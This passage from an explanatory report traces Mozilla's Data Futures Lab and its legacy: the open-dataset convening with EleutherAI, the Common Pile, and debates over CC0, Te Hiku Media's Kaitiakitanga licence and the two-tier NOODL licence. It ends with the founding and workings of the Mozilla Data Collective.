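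The two main case studies differed on whether a dataset should change after publication. EleutherAI wanted a standard dataset that researchers could reuse for years and had no plans to change the Common Pile after publishing it. Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus and YouTube-Commons, wanted a community to keep improving its datasets.

Baack and colleagues recommend that dataset builders plan for removals from the start, document them and encourage users to move to the latest version. They leave open what to do about old copies. Using only openly licensed text makes removal requests less frequent, since the rights holders have already agreed to reuse, but people may still object to what a text reveals about them.

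### The Lab's part in the convening

Baack and colleagues name Mozilla and EleutherAI as the conveners, not the Lab. The Lab's connection is through people.

Lisa Gutermuth, the Lab program officer who announced the 2024 awards, is one of the authors. Two of the four project leads, Stefan Baack and Kasia Odrozek, came from Mozilla Insights and had worked on the Lab's founding research. Longpre represented a current grantee, the Data Provenance Initiative, and Kasia Chmielinski represented an earlier one, the Data Nutrition Project. Michael Running Wolf of FLAIR attended but is not an author.

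Lewis-Jong, another author, took part as director of Common Voice. Kathleen Siminyu's link to that project is weaker. She had been a Common Voice fellow, but by then she worked for the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Mozilla lists her under that organization.

EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for testing language models, had received an award from the Mozilla Technology Fund, not from the Lab. The overlap in people makes it likely that the Lab's network helped attract participants to the event, but Mozilla has not described the Lab as an organiser or funder.

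### Transparency rules and toolkits

Mozilla was also working on what developers should have to disclose. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. In June 2024, Mozilla and Open Future, a European policy organisation, published a proposal for implementing this requirement. Baack and colleagues cite it in support of reproducibility. Two of the proposal's three authors, Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla and Paul Keller of Open Future, took part in the convening.

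The European Commission published its template for these summaries in July 2025. Developers have to name the main public datasets they used and, for text they scraped from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. That list could include a large newspaper but probably not a small blog. The proposal and the template concern the same duty, but that alone doesn't show that one influenced the other.

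In 2025 Mozilla and EleutherAI also released two toolkits, which Mozilla called the final milestone of their partnership. One helps developers turn audio into text on their own computers, so they don't have to send private recordings to a company. The other converts PDFs, web pages and other documents into a single plain format. Both address a practical obstacle that participants had raised in Amsterdam, since much public domain text exists only as scans. Neither solves the problem of rights, because a transcript of a copyrighted recording is subject to the same restrictions as the recording.

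### The Common Pile

In January 2025 Baack and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet trained a language model "at a meaningful scale" only on open access and public domain data, a claim that was out of date within five months. They also mentioned that Pleias had trained models on Common Corpus, so the claim depended on what counted as "meaningful".

The Common Pile, released in June 2025, contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and computer code. To test it, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, each with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained one on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion. They then compared each with models of the same size that other groups had trained on a similar amount of unlicensed text.

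The shorter run beat its rivals on more than half of the benchmarks. It did well on academic knowledge and especially code, but less well on everyday common sense, perhaps because the dataset has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. The longer run performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2.

This disproves the strong claim that a competent model needs unlicensed text, but it does not show that open text is enough for the best models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Data was already short at 2 trillion tokens, when the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

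The Common Pile also has two documented links to Mozilla. The Mozilla Foundation helped to pay for it, although Kandpal and colleagues do not mention the Lab. The builders used records from the Data Provenance Initiative, a Lab grantee, to choose fine-tuning datasets with reliable open licences. These datasets contributed little to the models. When the team left them out of a test run, the results hardly changed except on one benchmark.

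## The Lab's closure and the Mozilla Data Collective, 2024 to 2026

The Lab closed before the Common Pile came out. In November 2024 Siegel Family Endowment reported that the Lab had "ceased as a standalone initiative", without giving a reason, and called Champika Fernando the Lab's former director. The wider Mozilla Foundation was to adopt the Lab's practice of combining funding with tailored support. The same document still invited readers to the Lab's public events, so the decision was probably recent.

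That month the Mozilla Foundation also cut about 30% of its staff. Its executive director, Nabiha Syed, told employees that the advocacy and global programmes divisions were "no longer part of our structure", as Darmody reported in *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024). Mozilla would not say how many people were leaving. Tech.co's *Mozilla Foundation Makes Lay Offs for Second Time in 2024* (2024) put the workforce at around 120, so the cuts would amount to about 36 jobs.

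Mozilla denied that it was giving up advocacy. Brandon Borrman, its vice-president of communications, called advocacy "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and said that staff were "revisiting our approach to it", according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024). He also acknowledged that the Foundation was ending some past work but did not say which.

Neither Siegel Family Endowment nor the press reports connect the Lab's closure to the cuts. The Lab may have belonged to one of the closed divisions, since the vice-president for global programs was responsible for its work in 2021. But it had announced its last grants in March 2024, eight months before the cuts, and may already have been winding down.

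### The dispute over CC0

In the Lab's last year, Common Voice staff were asking contributors whether CC0 still suited them. Generative AI had made some less sure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026), communities that had given data enthusiastically began to ask who benefits when a few powerful companies absorb it into opaque systems. Some still wanted fully open licences, and others wanted more control, more transparency or payment.

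The critics' simplest complaint is that volunteers work unpaid while large companies profit. Okorie and Omino (2025), legal scholars who have written an alternative licence called NOODL, go further in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*. They argue that a standard open licence gives everyone the same rights, but people differ greatly in what they can do with those rights. For example, if volunteers release a speech dataset in Setswana, a multinational with its own data centres can soon build a product from it, while a start-up in Gaborone with the same permission can't pay for the computing.

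Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, Open Future's assessment of the licence, argues that timing makes this worse because the large company's product can take over the market before local developers have managed to use the data. Kathleen Siminyu had heard something similar from African start-ups that couldn't find investors. Tarkowski gives no figures for what companies have earned from African speech data, so his account of the incentives is plausible, but he doesn't measure their effect.

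Defenders of CC0 can point out that small developers need free data most, and that CC0 saves them from having to hire a lawyer, ask permission or check whether two datasets' licences are compatible. Okorie and Omino grant that standard open licences offer legal clarity and make it easier to share data across borders. One of their examples is Omphile, a linguist helping a start-up build a Sesotho language model, who is held back by a lack of annotated data. More open data would help her if she also found the money to train the model.

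Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025) lists uses of this kind for Common Voice: software that detects fake audio, a translation tool for doctors and patients, and a voice chatbot that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their land rights. A large company would have had little commercial reason to build the chatbot.

Both sides can be right, since the same release can help a land-rights project and a technology giant. But the popularity of CC0 is weak evidence that communities prefer it. Tarkowski reports that Okorie thinks funders often require it, and that she recalls a workshop where many language researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them. A project that has used CC0 can choose a new licence for future recordings, but it can't take back the rights it gave up in the old ones.

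### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station and media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, had rejected the idea that all data should be equally open before the Lab funded it. It holds recordings of elders telling their stories in Māori. The station used 300 hours of speech and open-source software such as Mozilla's DeepSpeech to build language tools, including a transcription program. The resulting system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, according to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

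Te Hiku had benefited from Mozilla's open code but did not want to give away its recordings on the same terms. Keoni Mahelona, who works there, told Siegel Family Endowment that "data equals land", and that outsiders had taken Māori land and were now coming for the data. Tarkowski quotes a similar argument from the licence, whose writers say that by simply open-sourcing their data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world".

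Under the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, people must ask Te Hiku for permission to use the data, and whatever they make with it must benefit Māori. A Māori school that wanted to build a pronunciation app would have a good case. A company that wanted to add Māori to its voice assistant would also have to ask, and Te Hiku could refuse even if the company offered to pay.

The Lab did not create this licence, but its 2022 infrastructure grant paid Te Hiku to complete the documentation for the licence and for Te Hiku's media platform, with examples that other Indigenous communities could use to write their own licences. Mahelona also credited Mozilla with bringing Te Hiku's story to people who would not otherwise have heard it. This licensing model takes work to copy because a guardian has to judge each request. A media organisation with staff can do that, but a scattered group of speakers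 may struggle.

### NOODL's two tiers

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) needs less case-by-case judgement, and most users can read the terms and start work. Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Omino of Strathmore University in Kenya developed it in 2024 with African dataset creators and other legal scholars.

Okorie founded the Data Science Law Lab, which won one of the Data Futures Lab's 2024 awards to design a data licence. The grant therefore very likely supported NOODL. But Tarkowski credits Common Voice and the Mozilla Data Collective with supporting the licence's development and doesn't mention the Data Futures Lab.

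The licence divides users into two tiers by location. The first covers Africa and every other country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, and the second covers high-income countries. Everyone must credit the creators and share adapted versions on the same terms, but users in the second tier must also give something back before they use the data.

A university in Nairobi, for example, can download a NOODL dataset of Kenyan speech and train a model on it without paying or negotiating. If it publishes a cleaned-up version of the dataset, it must credit the original creators and keep the NOODL terms. It may also sell a product based on the data, because NOODL has no general ban on commercial use.

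A multinational company in California has more to do:

1. It contacts the dataset's provider.
2. The provider names the benefit it wants. This could be money, but also computing time, training for local engineers or a part in developing the product.
3. The company delivers the benefit.
4. It can then use the data, with the same duties as the university to give credit and share adapted versions.

Where a data user is based only roughly indicates how powerful it is. A small charity in Portugal owes a benefit because Portugal is a high-income country, but Chinese technology companies owed none when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026. He saw no good reason to treat them differently from American companies. A multinational might also try to get the data through an office in Nairobi. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, responded to some of these problems with the Esethu licence, which distinguishes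 between Africa and the rest of the world. This covers Chinese companies, but it also groups a university in Bangladesh with a company in California.

### Open Future's assessment

The Mozilla Foundation commissioned Tarkowski's report, but he is frank about the licence's weaknesses. He worries most about enforcement, because a community would have to find out that a company had used its data without giving anything back, and then have some means of acting on it. He also finds the rules on benefits underdeveloped, with too few examples of what a provider might ask for. Okorie and Omino hope that communities will decide together what to ask for, but the licence doesn't oblige a provider to consult anyone.

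He values NOODL partly for its inconvenience, because a company that has to contact the provider can no longer treat the speakers as an invisible source of raw material. Speakers can also help choose the licence. Lilian Wanzare led work on the DhoNam dataset of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. She held workshops in which people who had helped create the dataset worked out how to share it, and they chose NOODL.

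Some advocates of openness objected that such a licence encloses the commons. Tarkowski replies that NOODL keeps the core of an open licence, with standard terms, credit and share-alike. His argument is convincing for the university in Nairobi, but the company in California loses the main convenience of an open licence, which is permission in advance.

Tarkowski describes NOODL as a single licence applied to a single dataset, DhoNam, but in the same month the Mozilla Data Collective home page showed two other datasets under NOODL. Both came from the Institute of African Digital Humanities, one of speech clips in Bamun and one of Yezoum audio and text with French equivalents. He may have finished his research before they appeared. His conclusion that NOODL remains an experiment still holds, because at least three datasets is very few on a platform that then had more than 470.

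### The Mozilla Data Collective

The Mozilla Data Collective is a platform on which organisations and communities share datasets on terms they choose. Its staff opened an early version in September 2025 and officially launched the platform on 6 November, just before the Mozilla Festival in Barcelona. They say on its website that it has "dual roots" in Common Voice and the Data Futures Lab.

The Collective's link to Common Voice is easier to trace than its link to the Lab. EM Lewis-Jong, the founder and chief executive, directed Common Voice and was also a vice-president of the Foundation, according to Mozilla. Members of the Common Voice team built the platform, which opened with Common Voice's recordings. The Foundation's announcements in November 2025 and May 2026 mention Common Voice but not the Lab. The Lab's influence is clearest in NOODL and in the idea of letting data holders set their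 own terms. Lewis-Jong had also been a technical adviser to the Lab.

Lewis-Jong told Cullen in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (2026) that dataset owners wanted different things in return for their data. Some wanted large Western labs to pay for a commercial licence. Others wanted to know what a developer planned to do, or offered free data in exchange for free use of the finished model. No single licence could satisfy all the owners.

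Uploaders to the Mozilla Data Collective can choose an existing licence or write their own. They can also restrict a dataset to research or education, or to certain places. In April 2026 the home page displayed CC0 recordings from Common Voice beside a Persian news archive whose licence barred commercial use. Individuals, cooperatives and trusts can all govern data on the platform. Cooperatives and trusts were among the seven approaches in the Lab's founding research.

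Staff review each organisation and dataset before accepting it. They reject copyrighted material if the uploader doesn't hold the rights, and don't accept fair use, an American exception to copyright, as a justification. This rule is stricter than the one behind many web-scraped training datasets.

### Access requests and enforcement

In May 2026 the Collective introduced Request to Access, which lets data providers decide who can download their files. For example, a museum might want only researchers to use its oral histories. A developer who wants the files must explain the intended use, and can download them only if the museum approves. NOODL providers could use the same feature to agree on a benefit with a company before giving it access.

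The museum has less control after the download. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* make the licence a contract between uploader and downloader, and the November 2025 version did not oblige Mozilla to monitor or enforce it. The Collective does check users' identities, and it has a takedown process and a community that reports misuse. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that these measures do not eliminate the risk of bad actors. The platform makes it easier to state conditions and to know who accepted them, but a small community might still have to pursue a large company that breaks them itself.

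### Payments

An uploader who charges for a dataset keeps the whole licence fee. The downloader pays the Collective another 5%, so a $1,000 licence costs the downloader $1,050. The Collective differs in this from a broker who takes an undisclosed share of the price.

Payments were not yet available when the Foundation wrote in November 2025 that communities could sell their datasets. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported the same. Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced on 19 May that payments were coming "soon", and in June SiliconANGLE still described them as forthcoming.

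The Collective opened "Compensated Datasets" to the public on 30 July 2026, according to Pangeanic (2026), a company that sells AI training data and was one of the first providers. Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* gives the same date. Pangeanic's datasets were not yet on sale because it was still preparing the listings. In September Lewis-Jong described the fees as current practice. Neither Pangeanic nor Lewis-Jong reported a completed sale, so the feature's value to communities is still unclear.

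Only verified organisations can list paid datasets, and the fee goes to the organisation. The people whose voices or writing are in a dataset get a share only if the organisation gives them one. Lewis-Jong said the Collective has rules on how data workers are paid and has turned down business that would break them. Their organisation's arrangements probably matter more to volunteers than the 100% figure.

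### A separate company

By May 2026 the Collective was a standalone British company, the first social enterprise the Foundation had incubated. Lewis-Jong calls it "mission-locked", meaning that its governance ties it to its purpose. She told SiliconANGLE that if it doesn't meet both its mission and financial targets, "we don't get to exist". The aim was to avoid both a charity's difficulty in paying for large infrastructure and a start-up's pressure from investors to grow.

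The Foundation has committed up to $10 million and had provided $5 million by May. That $5 million is more than three times what the Lab gave out in grants, though the Lab also paid for staff and events. The new company will probably need support for some time, because at 5% it would take $100 million in licence sales to bring in $5 million.

By then more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, including Romansh newspapers from Switzerland and oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon. The datasets are less varied than the total makes them seem, because Common Voice publishes a separate one for each language.

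### Common Voice on the new platform

Since October 2025, developers have had to download Common Voice datasets from the Collective, as Mozilla Foundation announced on Hugging Face. They need an account and must accept the platform's terms of service.

The recordings stayed under CC0. In April 2026 that licence still covered version 25.0 of the scripted recordings and a newer collection in which people answer questions in their own words. The Collective can now see who downloads the data, which gives critics of CC0 some transparency but no payment or control.

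By November 2025, Common Voice had grown to more than 30,000 hours of speech in about 300 languages. English no longer dominates it, and in version 25.0 the Pashto recordings take up more space (98 gigabytes) than the English ones (88 gigabytes).

Mozilla has published different figures for the number of contributors. The Foundation's announcement of November 2025 gives "over 1 million" in the main text but 750,000 in Lewis-Jong's biography. Elsewhere, Mozilla puts the community at half a million people, and SiliconANGLE wrote "more than a half-million" as late as June 2026. Some of these figures are probably old. They may also count different groups, such as everyone who ever took part or only people who recorded speech, but Mozilla doesn't define "contributor" alongside any of them. "At least half a million" is the safest figure.
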